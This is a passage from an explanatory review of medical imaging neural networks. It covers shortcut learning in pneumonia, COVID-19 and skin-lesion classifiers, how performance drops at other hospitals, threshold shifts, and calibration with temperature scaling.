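| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well at Indiana as on the internal test. With the most unequal rates, the internal AUC rose by 16 points and the Indiana AUC fell by 9. A developer who looked only at the internal test would have picked the network that did worst at Indiana.

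This design isolates the cause because the two training hospitals, the number of images from each, the overall prevalence, the network design and the Indiana test are the same in every row. Differences between Indiana's scanners and the others cannot explain the pattern, since they were also present when the pneumonia rates were equal and the loss was under one point. The internal score also rises whichever hospital has more pneumonia, which makes one hospital's labels an unlikely explanation.

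The variety of pneumonia cases also changes. In the first row, 99% of them come from Mount Sinai, so the network sees few examples of how pneumonia looks at NIH. This could lower the Indiana score even if the network used no shortcut, but it would hardly explain why the internal score rises in both directions.

The conditions in the experiment were plausible. The real pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai was 28 times the rate at NIH, which falls between the experiment's ninefold and 99-fold differences.

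The main weakness is that Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The confidence intervals for the AUCs of 0.732 (95% CI 0.645 to 0.819) and 0.641 (95% CI 0.552 to 0.730) overlap, so the evidence that unequal rates harmed performance at Indiana is only suggestive. The evidence that the internal gains failed to carry over is much stronger, because the interval for the internal AUC of 0.899 (95% CI 0.885 to 0.914) lies above both.

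The hospitals also differed in ways that nobody could fully measure. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines used on patients too ill to travel to the radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia as present if a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. Zech and colleagues did not fix an analysis plan in advance, and they could not establish exactly which features their networks used.

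### COVID-19 networks

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took images of infected patients from one collection and images of uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the collections then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) recreated this arrangement. Its first dataset combined 408 COVID-19 radiographs from journal figures and websites with 112,120 older radiographs from NIH. Its second took both groups from the Valencia region of Spain, although the uninfected patients came from one hospital and the infected ones from several.

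Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on images from their own dataset and poorly on the other, so drawing all the images from one region was not enough to make the networks generalise.

DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the loss. Simpler networks, which might have been less prone to picking up irrelevant detail, showed the same gap. They also considered whether COVID-19 might look different in the two datasets, since journals tend to print striking cases while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. The gap remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

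The researchers then took one radiograph of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it, and swapped the markers that show the patient's left or right side. For the uninfected patient, the swap raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85. This multiplies the odds by about a million, enough to turn a probability of 0.1% into 99.9%. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had as large an effect. For the infected patient, swapping the markers lowered the log odds by 5.63, more than any random patch did.

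Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they usually appear in the COVID-19 collection, multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700. These edits show how a confident error can arise, because changing a marker or the patient's posture moved the output from one extreme towards the other while the lungs stayed the same. The figures come from individual images, so they do not measure the average effect.

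The networks made some use of the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of program to alter radiographs until they looked as if they came from the opposite group. Besides changing markers and image borders, it made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, so the networks could have learned from real signs of disease. The researchers conclude that these signs account for only a minority of the networks' performance. They infer this from the half of that performance that was lost and from shortcuts that still work elsewhere.

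Another way to look for a shortcut is to cover the part of the image that would show the disease. In one such occlusion test, researchers trained six networks on a public dataset of 184 COVID-19 images and 5,000 others, then covered the lungs with a black box. A network that still separates the two groups must be using something outside the lungs. As a control, the researchers covered a random part of each image instead.

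A widely cited COVID-19 network scored perfectly on its internal test but close to chance on images from elsewhere. Networks not pretrained on chest X-rays generally kept an AUC of about 0.8 or higher with the lungs covered. One of them, pretrained on ordinary photographs, scored only 0.04 below the control. Two networks pretrained on other chest X-rays fell to within 0.15 of chance when the lungs were covered, and their scores were the most stable across hospitals.

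The researchers took this as evidence that earlier training on X-rays discourages shortcuts, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. One of those two networks had an AUC of only 0.629 even with the lungs visible, which is within 0.15 of chance. The other had already learned from thousands of additional COVID-19 images. The black box may also cover a marker, and it cannot reveal a shortcut within the lungs.

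Results on CT scans were mixed. In *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models*, Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021) trained the same network design on three public datasets and on one private dataset from a hospital in Iran, then tested each network on the other datasets. They identified several likely shortcuts. Images taken from PDF files had lower resolution than those from hospital files. Some slices showed mostly heart and very little lung, so a network might learn the position of the slice instead of the disease.

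Performance varied widely, but some networks transferred well. The best F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who are ill, was 86% on an outside dataset. Horry and colleagues also used scans from Moscow that radiologists had graded by how much of the lung was affected. The scores from a combination of their two best networks rose almost linearly with severity. The combination's average accuracy was 75% for scans with no affected lung and 96% for the most severe grade. A network that had learned only the quirks of its own training images would be unlikely to show this pattern. However, the figures may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers combined only their best networks.

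Developers can also test a dataset for shortcuts before training a diagnostic network on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one possible shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, that shortcut is present. If none can, the dataset may still contain shortcuts that nobody tested for. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

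### Ink, chest drains and other traces of medical care

Some shortcuts come from doctors' work. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it, so ink in a photograph suggests that a doctor was already worried. In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues at Heidelberg University tested a network that had European approval as a medical device. They used images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink.

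The network correctly classified 90 of the harmless moles without ink, but only 49 with it. The ink raised the network's scores in general, so it also detected all 23 melanomas instead of 22. When the researchers cropped out the ink, the network correctly classified 104 of the harmless moles. The errors were mostly false alarms, which may lead to unnecessary surgery but are less dangerous than missed cancers.

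Chest drains can cause a network to miss a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax. A drain is a tube that lets trapped air out of the chest of a patient with this condition. Zech and colleagues note that drains often appear in NIH images labelled with pneumothorax, so a network may learn to detect the easily visible tube instead of the collapsed lung, which can be subtle. In an emergency department, it might then miss the condition in untreated patients because they don't have a drain yet.

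Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured this effect in 2020. Their network detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.94 in patients who had a drain and 0.77 in those without one. The overall score lay between the two and did not show the difference. Testing the network at another hospital might not show it either, because other hospitals also treat collapsed lungs with drains.

The COVID-19 networks studied by DeGrave and colleagues could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at those that supplied the training data. If either feature is related to the diagnosis in both places, it can raise a network's score on an external test even when the network has detected no sign of disease. External tests are therefore good at exposing shortcuts peculiar to one hospital but often miss those that many hospitals share.

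A related problem affects networks that read tumour samples. ecancer's *AI cancer tools risk shortcut learning rather than detecting true biology* reports an analysis of more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers. A network meant to detect mutations in the BRAF gene might instead learn to recognise microsatellite instability, a pattern of DNA-copying errors that often accompanies BRAF mutations. Unlike ink on the skin, microsatellite instability is a real property of the tumour, but the prediction becomes unreliable in patients who have only one of the two.

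Some clues from outside the diseased organ do help to predict disease. Patients X-rayed with a portable machine are often too ill to leave the ward, and pneumonia is more common among such patients. Zech and colleagues accept that a network using this clue may generalise well, but they object that it would have little clinical use, since the doctor who ordered the portable X-ray already knows how ill the patient is.

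### Networks that differ only by chance

Training begins with random weights and shows the images in a random order, so two runs with the same data and settings produce different networks. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues examined how much this matters. They called the problem underspecification, meaning that many different networks fit the training data and score equally well on the internal test, so the test cannot show which will work elsewhere.

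In one experiment, researchers trained networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. The networks performed almost identically on images from familiar cameras but differed more on images from a type of camera absent from training. Similarly, networks trained to classify skin conditions had nearly equal overall accuracy but performed differently on some skin types.

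Shortcuts are one explanation. Suppose one network relies mainly on the lungs and another mainly on a marker that predicts the diagnosis almost perfectly in the training data. Both will do well on internal tests, and which one the developers get is a matter of chance. Only a test on images where the marker no longer predicts the disease can distinguish them.

This also makes published results harder to check. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave explains that researchers tend to publish directions for building a network instead of the trained network, and that randomness in training means the same directions can produce a range of networks. His team therefore made and examined hundreds of them. A hospital that has tested one network cannot assume that a retrained version will behave the same way, even if its internal score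 is identical.

### What reduces shortcuts

The experiments support changing the data more than changing the network. Janizek told Physics World that new designs had a limited effect on the COVID-19 results, whereas better data had a large one. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study supply both infected and uninfected patients, so that a network cannot infer infection from the hospital alone. Zech and colleagues' group with equal pneumonia rates directly supports this advice, although an AUC of 0.73 is hardly good enough for diagnosis.

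Simply adding images may not help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. If the extra images have the same link between source and disease, they only give the network more examples of the shortcut. The paper also notes that shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to particular designs.

Another remedy is to mark where the disease is in the training images. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) compared networks trained with one label for the whole radiograph with networks trained on more detailed annotations. The whole-image labels led to shortcuts. Detailed annotations improved diagnosis, especially on external data, and changed which regions of the image the networks relied on. The drawback is that somebody has to mark the findings on each image.

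Unsupervised domain adaptation, a popular correction, trains a network to ignore which dataset an image came from. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this cannot work if all the infected patients come from one dataset and all the uninfected patients from another. Removing everything that distinguishes the datasets would also remove everything that distinguishes infected from uninfected patients.

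### From experiments to products on sale

These experiments show that shortcuts can cause failures, but not how often products on sale fail in this way. In most of them, researchers built their own networks from public images, sometimes under deliberately extreme conditions. The Heidelberg group tested an approved product, but its test covered only 130 lesions and one kind of mark, too few to estimate a failure rate for ordinary clinics. Estimating that rate would require testing a representative sample of products on the patients they are actually used for and checking the results against reliable diagnoses.

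The COVID-19 networks may have done little harm because few hospitals used them. In a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave described their clinical use as "rare or nonexistent", but acknowledged that the data on deployment were incomplete.

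## Tests on images from other hospitals

External tests show how much performance finished networks lose at another hospital, but unlike the shortcut experiments, they rarely isolate the cause. Published tests suggest that most networks lose some performance and about a quarter lose a lot. Researchers cannot yet tell from a network's description whether it will do badly.

### How much performance changes

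*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) gives the most direct estimate for diagnostic networks. Yu and colleagues searched PubMed, an index of medical papers, for peer-reviewed studies published between January 2015 and April 2021 that tested a network on outside images. Two reviewers independently selected the studies that qualified, 83 in all, covering 86 algorithms. Of the 86 algorithms, 70 (81%) did worse on outside images than on internal ones. Ridley's news report on the review, *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, gives the full range of results.

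| Change on outside images, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Share of the 86 algorithms |
|---|---|
| Loss of 0.10 or more | 24.4% |
| Loss of 0.05 to 0.10 | 24.4% |
| Change of less than 0.05 | 46.5% |
| Gain of 0.05 to 0.10 | 3.5% |
| Gain of 0.10 or more | 1.1% |

Some of these changes are probably noise, because the outside datasets were much smaller than the ones used for development. With 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients, a network whose true AUC is 0.90 can easily score between 0.84 and 0.96. But noise should produce gains about as often as losses, and 42 algorithms lost at least 0.05 while only four gained that much.

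Another part of the loss may occur because developers reused the test set to choose between versions of a network, which inflated the internal scores. Inflated scores tend to fall on any new images, even those from the same hospital.

Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed a wider field of 535 studies published from 2015 to 2019. Only 77 allowed a direct comparison between internal performance and performance at an outside institution. Performance fell by an average of 6% at the outside institution, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. Sixty of the 77 lost 10% or less. This review, known as RAISE, is a less precise guide to classifiers because its largest group of studies (39%) had networks outline an organ or tumour, a task with its own scoring system. An average across such different measures is hard to interpret.

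Newer reviews disagree about the size of the typical loss. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for diagnostic CT and MRI studies published since 2022 and found only six that met their criteria. The median AUC loss was about 0.03, but specificity fell by as much as 24 percentage points. Six studies are too few for a dependable median, and the review's main table lists a study of nasopharynx (upper throat) scans under prostate cancer.

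*Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026), a July preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, reports a median loss of 0.09 across 100 studies. Its method is a reason for caution because the main search returned exactly 100 records and the researchers kept all of them, whereas Suleman and colleagues kept six of 342. The researchers also tried to predict each study's loss from 13 reported features, such as the number of training images and the type of network, but their predictions were less accurate than using the average loss for every study. This is consistent with the more reliable finding by Yu and colleagues that no feature of a study was associated with the size of its loss.

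The review *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* found a pooled sensitivity of 89% in internal tests and 83% in external tests, with AUCs of 0.93 and 0.90 respectively. The internal figures come from 15 studies and the external figures from eight, so the difference doesn't measure how any particular network's performance changed on external images.

All these figures come from published results. Kelly and colleagues suspect publication bias because so many of the studies report high performance on both internal and external tests, and Yu and colleagues list it as a possible limitation. If researchers tend not to publish results for networks that fail at a second hospital, the true losses are larger than the published ones. The bias is hard to measure and may not be severe. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a review of programs that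 predict intensive care outcomes from data other than images, found an average AUC loss of 0.037 and no obvious publication bias.

Many networks never undergo an external test. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found external tests in only 40 of 213 studies. Most of those 40 used a different public dataset, which was sometimes only another year's edition of the one used for training. *Real-world assessment of a deep learning neural network algorithm* (Shea, Wesolowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of more than 30 prostate MRI studies used truly external images.

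### A capsule endoscopy classifier at a second hospital

Capsule endoscopy uses a swallowed camera that takes about 50,000 pictures of the gut. A specialist needs 30 to 40 minutes to review them, and only a few show anything wrong. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of a comprehensive binary classification model*, trained a network to pick out the images with inflammation, abnormal blood vessels or bleeding. They used 400,000 images from 84 patients at a South Korean hospital, setting 80,000 aside for the internal test. They then tested the network on about 257,000 images from 30 patients at a second hospital, keeping the threshold at 0.5.

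| | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.922 |
| Sensitivity | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| Specificity | 98.7% | 76.0% |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 85.5% |

Although an AUC of 0.922 is still high, the loss of specificity would cause many more false alarms. If 1,000 of a patient's 50,000 images were abnormal, the network would wrongly flag about 640 normal images at the first hospital's error rate and about 11,800 at the second's. At the second hospital's rate, only 7% of all flagged images would be abnormal. Kim and colleagues report a much higher figure of 89.8%, but they calculated it on a test set in which 69% of the images were abnormal.

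Differences in capsule model or labellers don't explain the loss, because both hospitals used the same model and the same three specialists labelled the images from both. The mix of findings did differ. Bleeding was more common in the second hospital's images and accounted for 86% of the abnormal images that the network missed there. But applying the second hospital's error rate for each type of image to the first hospital's mix raises sensitivity only to 90.9% and lowers specificity to 71%. Most of the loss therefore came from higher error rates on the same types of image.

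Kim and colleagues attribute the loss to differences between the two hospitals' patients, but the design of the internal test may explain just as much of it. The test images came from the same 84 patients as the training images, and neighbouring frames of one video can be almost identical. The network had probably been trained on near-copies of many test images, so 97.2% probably overstates its sensitivity for new patients even at the first hospital. Without an internal test on new patients, nobody can tell how much of the loss came from changing hospitals.

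### Why a fixed threshold can fail

If a different scanner lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking of patients stays the same, so the AUC does not change, but the scores of some diseased patients fall below the threshold.

Suppose a network's raw scores follow one bell curve for healthy patients, centred on 0, and another for diseased patients, centred on 2.5. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1, and the developers set the threshold halfway between their centres, at 1.25.

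| | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 89% | 89% | 0.96 |
| New hospital, every score 1 lower | 60% | 99% | 0.96 |
| New hospital, every score 1 higher | 99% | 60% | 0.96 |

All three would look equally good in a paper that reported only the AUC, although the network misses 40% of diseased patients in the middle row. The shift would also make the network's confidence scores inaccurate.

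A milder version of this seems to have happened to one of the networks that Suleman and colleagues reviewed, which distinguished COVID-19 from influenza and healthy lungs on CT scans. Its AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.90, but its sensitivity fell from 87.9% to 83.4% and its specificity rose from 87.2% to 91.2%, as would happen if its scores had shifted down. When only the scores have shifted, the hospital can restore the original balance between sensitivity and specificity by choosing a new threshold using its own labelled images.

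A new threshold helps much less when the ranking has worsened. Another network in the same review detected neck fractures on CT scans. In a group of older trauma patients, its sensitivity barely changed (from 85% to 86%), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. A uniform rise in scores would have increased sensitivity too, so scores must have risen more for patients without fractures than for those with them. Suleman and colleagues suggest that age-related changes in the spine or poorer scans may be responsible. The test included only 50 patients without a fracture, so the true specificity could plausibly be from the mid-50s to the low 80s.

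The capsule network also became less reliable at scoring positive images above negative ones, which lowered its AUC. If the scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.922 and a sensitivity of 89.7% imply a specificity of 77%, close to the 76.0% that Kim and colleagues measured. On the same assumption, a threshold that restored the sensitivity to 97.2% would reduce the specificity to about 54%.

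Researchers can test for threshold failure by using the old threshold at the new hospital. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, did so with four large collections of chest X-rays from Boston, Stanford, the NIH and Spain. They trained seven network designs on each collection and tested them on the other three. Performance fell substantially, especially the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many flagged patients are ill as the threshold changes. Both measures also fall when a disease becomes rarer, so they may overstate how much ability the networks lost. Wrong labels at a new hospital can also lower a network's score, and two radiologists who checked samples from two of the collections often disagreed with the recorded diagnoses.

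### Networks that kept their performance

For nearly half of the algorithms that Yu and colleagues reviewed, performance changed by less than 0.05 on external images. In the review by Suleman and colleagues, a network that classified cancer in the bones on CT scans was 92.3% accurate internally and 91.1% accurate on scans from other hospitals. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan classifier that was 96.4% accurate on an international research dataset and 98.2% accurate at a hospital in Jammu, India. In *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of eye cancer studies, the AUC of an image-based network rose from 0.864 to 0.931 in an independent group of patients.

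These gains are less impressive than they look, because a score also depends on how hard the cases are. AuntMinnie's *Accuracy of AI algorithms may drop with independent data* reports a study that trained the same network design at the NIH and Rhode Island Hospital to classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal.

| | AUC on NIH images | AUC on Rhode Island images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at the NIH | 0.900 | 0.924 |
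| Trained at Rhode Island Hospital | 0.855 | 0.960 |

The NIH network scored higher on the Rhode Island images than on images from its own hospital because the Rhode Island images were easier. It still scored 0.036 lower on them than the network trained at Rhode Island, which scored 0.960. To measure fairly how much performance a network loses at a new hospital, studies therefore need to compare it with a locally trained network, which few do.

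Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes a similar warning from Yu and colleagues. In the study where performance improved most on outside images, those images came from a public breast ultrasound collection with very straightforward examples. An outside dataset can also contain clues to the diagnosis, such as text burned into the image.

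Other networks have failed almost completely. The trade publication HealthExec reports that six mammography networks had AUCs of 0.71 to 0.95 on one dataset but 0.44 to 0.65 on three others. In *Interpretable Prostate Cancer Detection using a Small Cohort of MRI Images* (2026), every neural network scored close to chance on an outside dataset. A simpler program had an AUC of 0.277, so it usually ranked healthy images above diseased ones. The test was unusually hard because the training images were flat JPEG and PNG files and the outside ones were three-dimensional scans. A hospital is unlikely to make that particular switch, but the result shows that a small training set can leave a network badly prepared for a change of format.

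Similar equipment may be one reason some networks transfer well. *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* reports that a network trained at one institution worked on scans from several others that used the same manufacturer's machines. This is encouraging for hospitals with matching scanners, but it is little evidence of how well the network would work at other hospitals.

### Differences between groups of patients

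A classifier's performance at a new hospital can fall much more for one group of patients than it does on average. In 2022 Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues collected 656 photographs of skin conditions from Stanford's clinics, with almost equal numbers from patients with the lightest and the darkest skin. Laboratory examination of tissue had confirmed every diagnosis. The AUCs of three existing algorithms were 27% to 36% lower on these photographs than in their original tests.

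The algorithms did worse on dark skin than on light skin, and worse on uncommon diseases. Dermatologists who looked at the photographs also did worse on dark skin, which matters because dermatologists' opinions are often used as training labels. The overall drop in performance may exaggerate what would happen in an ordinary clinic, since doctors remove tissue mainly when a diagnosis is in doubt. This objection applies less to the gap between skin tones, because both groups of patients were selected in the same way. The gap closed when the researchers trained the algorithms further on the new photographs, so a lack of suitable training images probably caused much of it.

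Equalising a network's error rates between groups of patients at one hospital doesn't ensure that they stay equal at another. A network can often infer a patient's race from an X-ray, and it may use race as a shortcut to the diagnosis. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues studied this problem in 2024, mainly with chest X-rays. They found that standard corrections could equalise error rates on images like those used for training, but the networks that were fairest on those images were often not the fairest elsewhere. Suleman and colleagues, summarising the work, report that networks that depended less on demographic information tended to keep both their accuracy and their fairness in new settings.

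A correction that works at one hospital can cause errors at another. Suppose a network misses more disease in women than in men, so its developers lower the threshold for women until the two sensitivities match. If the gap arose because most of the women were examined on an old scanner, it would not exist at a hospital that examines everyone on one modern machine. There, the lower threshold would cause extra false alarms among women without correcting any gap.

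Rafferty and Rajan more recently compared performance across age and sex, again with fixed thresholds, and found that it was lower in groups under-represented in the data. Many developers still train on the public collections used in that study, so many networks could have the same weakness.

### Training remedies

The simplest remedy is to train on images from more hospitals. In a study cited by Suleman and colleagues, five institutions jointly trained a network on their 610,000 chest X-rays without sharing the images. The network did better on outside images than networks trained at one institution. Suleman and colleagues also noticed that performance fell less for networks trained at several centres. Zech and colleagues also got their best result at Indiana from a network trained on images from both of the other hospital systems.

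However, Yu and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the number of training institutions and external performance. One reason may be that adding hospitals usually also adds images, and the images could be what helps. *Application of a validated prostate MRI deep learning system* describes an attempt to separate the two effects. Adding 204 examinations from a second institution to 806 from the first did not improve the network at either institution, and the size of the training set mattered more than the variety of scanners or institutions. All the scans came from one manufacturer's machines, so the second institution may have added little variety.

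A hospital can also add its own images to the training set. Kim and colleagues expect this would raise the capsule network's accuracy at the second hospital above 95%, but they warn that training a network on new images can make it worse on the old ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This is much less of a problem for a hospital that only needs the network to work on its own patients than for a developer who wants one network for every hospital.

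Image augmentation makes altered copies of the training images to give the network more varied examples. It is especially useful in pathology, where laboratories stain tissue with dyes and the colours differ between laboratories. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) compared 28 training methods on the task of telling dividing cells from lookalikes. For each tumour type, the researchers trained on the other types and tested on that one. The best method was stain augmentation, which varies the colours of the training images. It beat many mathematically more elaborate methods, probably because it targets a difference researchers already knew about.

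Augmentation can also create new images. Suleman and colleagues describe a network for finding multiple sclerosis in brain scans. Its developers added artificial lesions made by a generative adversarial network, a pair of programs in which one makes images and the other classifies images as real or artificial. The external AUC was 0.836 without these lesions and 0.933 with them. This gain of nearly 0.10 is as large as the losses that Yu and colleagues call substantial, but it comes from one study with few details of how patients were selected.

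A third approach changes the new images instead of the training set. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026), a preprint on classifying breast density, uses histogram matching, which adjusts the brightness values within the breast so that mammograms from different manufacturers have a similar distribution of greys. It reports that this simple step beat two well-known generalisation methods on two outside datasets. Here too, the correction addressed a known difference between machines.

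More ambitious methods try to make the network learn only features that all sites share. In domain-adversarial training, a second part of the network predicts which scanner an image came from, and the main part is penalised when the prediction is right, so it learns to discard information that identifies the scanner. *Domain Adversarial RetinaNet as a Reference Algorithm* (2021) applied this to finding dividing cells in breast cancer. The method improved results mainly on scanners absent from training, while results on the others stayed about the same. The algorithm's F1 score of 0.718 was in line with those of earlier algorithms trained and tested on images from a single source. In the contest for which it served as a reference, only four of 17 submitted algorithms did better. However, as DeGrave and colleagues observed of the COVID-19 datasets, this kind of method fails when the source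 and the diagnosis coincide.

The newest remedy is to train a large network on a very large collection of images, often without diagnoses, and then adapt it to a task with a smaller set of labelled images. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* found that networks pretrained this way could match conventional ones at a new site using 1% to 33% as many labelled images for retraining. The hospital therefore needs far fewer labelled images, but it still has to supply some.

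Pretraining doesn't remove the traces of the hospital. In 2025 Edwin de Jong, Eric Marcus and Jonas Teuwen examined ten public pathology networks of this kind. Similar images should lie close together in a network's internal representation, so they checked whether an image's neighbours shared its tissue type or its hospital. All ten networks strongly represented the hospital, and biological similarities outweighed it in only one, by a small margin. When classifiers built on these networks named the wrong cancer, it was often because the image resembled images of another cancer from the same hospital.

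Classifiers could also use the source of a radiology image as a shortcut, since Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to recognise which of four chest X-ray collections an image came from with almost perfect accuracy. Zech and colleagues' experiment suggests that the danger is greatest when somebody adapts a pretrained network using data in which the disease is more common at one hospital.

### One external test and the next hospital

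Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, argue that hospitals put too much trust in external tests. Researchers usually choose outside datasets because they are available. Success on one is evidence about that hospital's patients during that period, but a company may then sell the program in hundreds of other places. Their main example is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records. Its maker, Epic, reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83 at three healthcare systems, but later studies elsewhere found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic has since said it will adapt a new version to each site.

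The statistics support them. For the purpose of predicting the next hospital, a test on 100,000 images from one hospital is a sample of one. Suppose that a network has passed at $k$ hospitals chosen at random and failed at none, and let $q$ be the share of all hospitals where it would fail. The chance of $k$ passes in a row is $(1-q)^k$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest failure rate that the results leave reasonably open:

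$$q=1-0.05^{1/k}.$$

After one success, $q$ is 95%, so the test rules out almost nothing. It is 63% after three successes and 26% after ten, and it falls to 5% only after 59. Real test hospitals are rarely a random sample, which makes the evidence even weaker.

Youssef and colleagues propose "recurring local validation", in which every hospital tests a program on its own patients before using it and repeats the test regularly, because patients, equipment and practice change. A hospital with too few past records for a first test can run the program in "silent mode", recording its answers without acting on them and comparing them with the eventual diagnoses. Staff can then use the same cases to adjust the program. The proposal also covers whether the program improves care under local rules and staffing, which cannot be determined from an AUC measured elsewhere.

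Their case is strongest, as they acknowledge, for programs that use "operational inputs", meaning information about how a hospital delivers care, such as which tests doctors order. The sepsis program works from hospital records, which are full of such information. One could argue that the case is weaker for X-rays, because they show the body, and bodies differ less between hospitals than routines do. Many image networks lost little or no performance at other hospitals, which supports this argument. The shortcut experiments weaken it, because an image can also reveal how care was delivered, such as whether staff used a portable machine or had already treated the patient.

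External tests serve a different purpose from local trials, because they can rule out a bad network before every hospital has to discover the problem for itself. For example, hospitals could reject the mammography networks with external AUCs of 0.44 to 0.65 without running local trials. Local adjustment also has a drawback. It leaves each hospital with a slightly different network, so good results at one hospital become weaker evidence about the others.

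Local testing also needs more patients than many hospitals have. A hospital needs about 85 patients with the disease to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% at the 5% significance level. A specialist ward where 30% of patients have the disease would have to check the diagnoses of fewer than 300 people to find 85 cases, but a screening clinic where 1% have it would have to check about 8,500 for each round of testing. A small clinic might take years to see that many people, and in the meantime it would have to rely on results from similar hospitals.

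## How confident networks are when they are wrong

In most measurements, when a network becomes less accurate on images from a new hospital, its confidence falls by less than its accuracy. The gap varies widely, and some networks stay well calibrated on images from elsewhere.

### Overconfidence in older and newer networks

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that larger and more accurate networks did not. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had a calibration error of 0.165, compared with 0.049 for a five-layer network of an older design.

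Training encourages overconfidence. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still reduce its training penalty by becoming more confident in the same answers. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse, so developers who tracked only accuracy would have had no reason to stop training earlier.

Those test images came from the same population as the training images. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, distorted ordinary photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew, with every method they used to estimate confidence. Good calibration on the original photographs was a poor predictor of calibration on the distorted ones.

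However, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three recent network designs were underconfident on familiar photographs. One, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094, mostly because its confidence was too low. On a newer collection of photographs, the three designs' calibration errors fell by 0.022 to 0.037. A shift in the data tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which here offset part of the underconfidence.

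This advantage did not carry over to medicine. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and other networks on images of skin lesions and then distorted the test images, calibration error again rose with the error rate. They suggest that the earlier resilience came from pretraining on vast numbers of similar photographs, which medical networks lack. The distortions were artificial, so the experiment does not show how well the networks would do on images from another clinic.

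### Temperature scaling

The usual correction for poor calibration is temperature scaling. It divides every raw score by one constant, the temperature $T$, before converting the score to a probability:

$$p=\sigma(z/T).$$

Developers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest penalty on held-out images with known diagnoses. A raw score of 2 gives 88% confidence. With $T=0.8$ the score becomes 2.5 and the confidence 92%, while with $T=2.5$ the score becomes 0.8 and the confidence 69%. A temperature above 1 therefore corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence. Scores keep their sign and patients stay in the same order, so accuracy and AUC do not change.

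Temperature scaling works well on familiar images. It cut the calibration error of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013 and beat more complicated corrections on most of their image datasets. But the fit assumes that later images come from the same population as the held-out images. Ovadia and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on the original photographs worked for mild distortions but much less well for strong ones. For one of the newer networks that Hekler and colleagues tested, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two strongest levels of distortion, compared with no correction.

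A wrong temperature can change which cases a doctor reviews. If a hospital sends every answer below 90% confidence for review, a doctor will see a case with a raw score of 2 when the score is unscaled, but not when it is scaled with $T=0.8$.

### Chest X-rays from a second hospital

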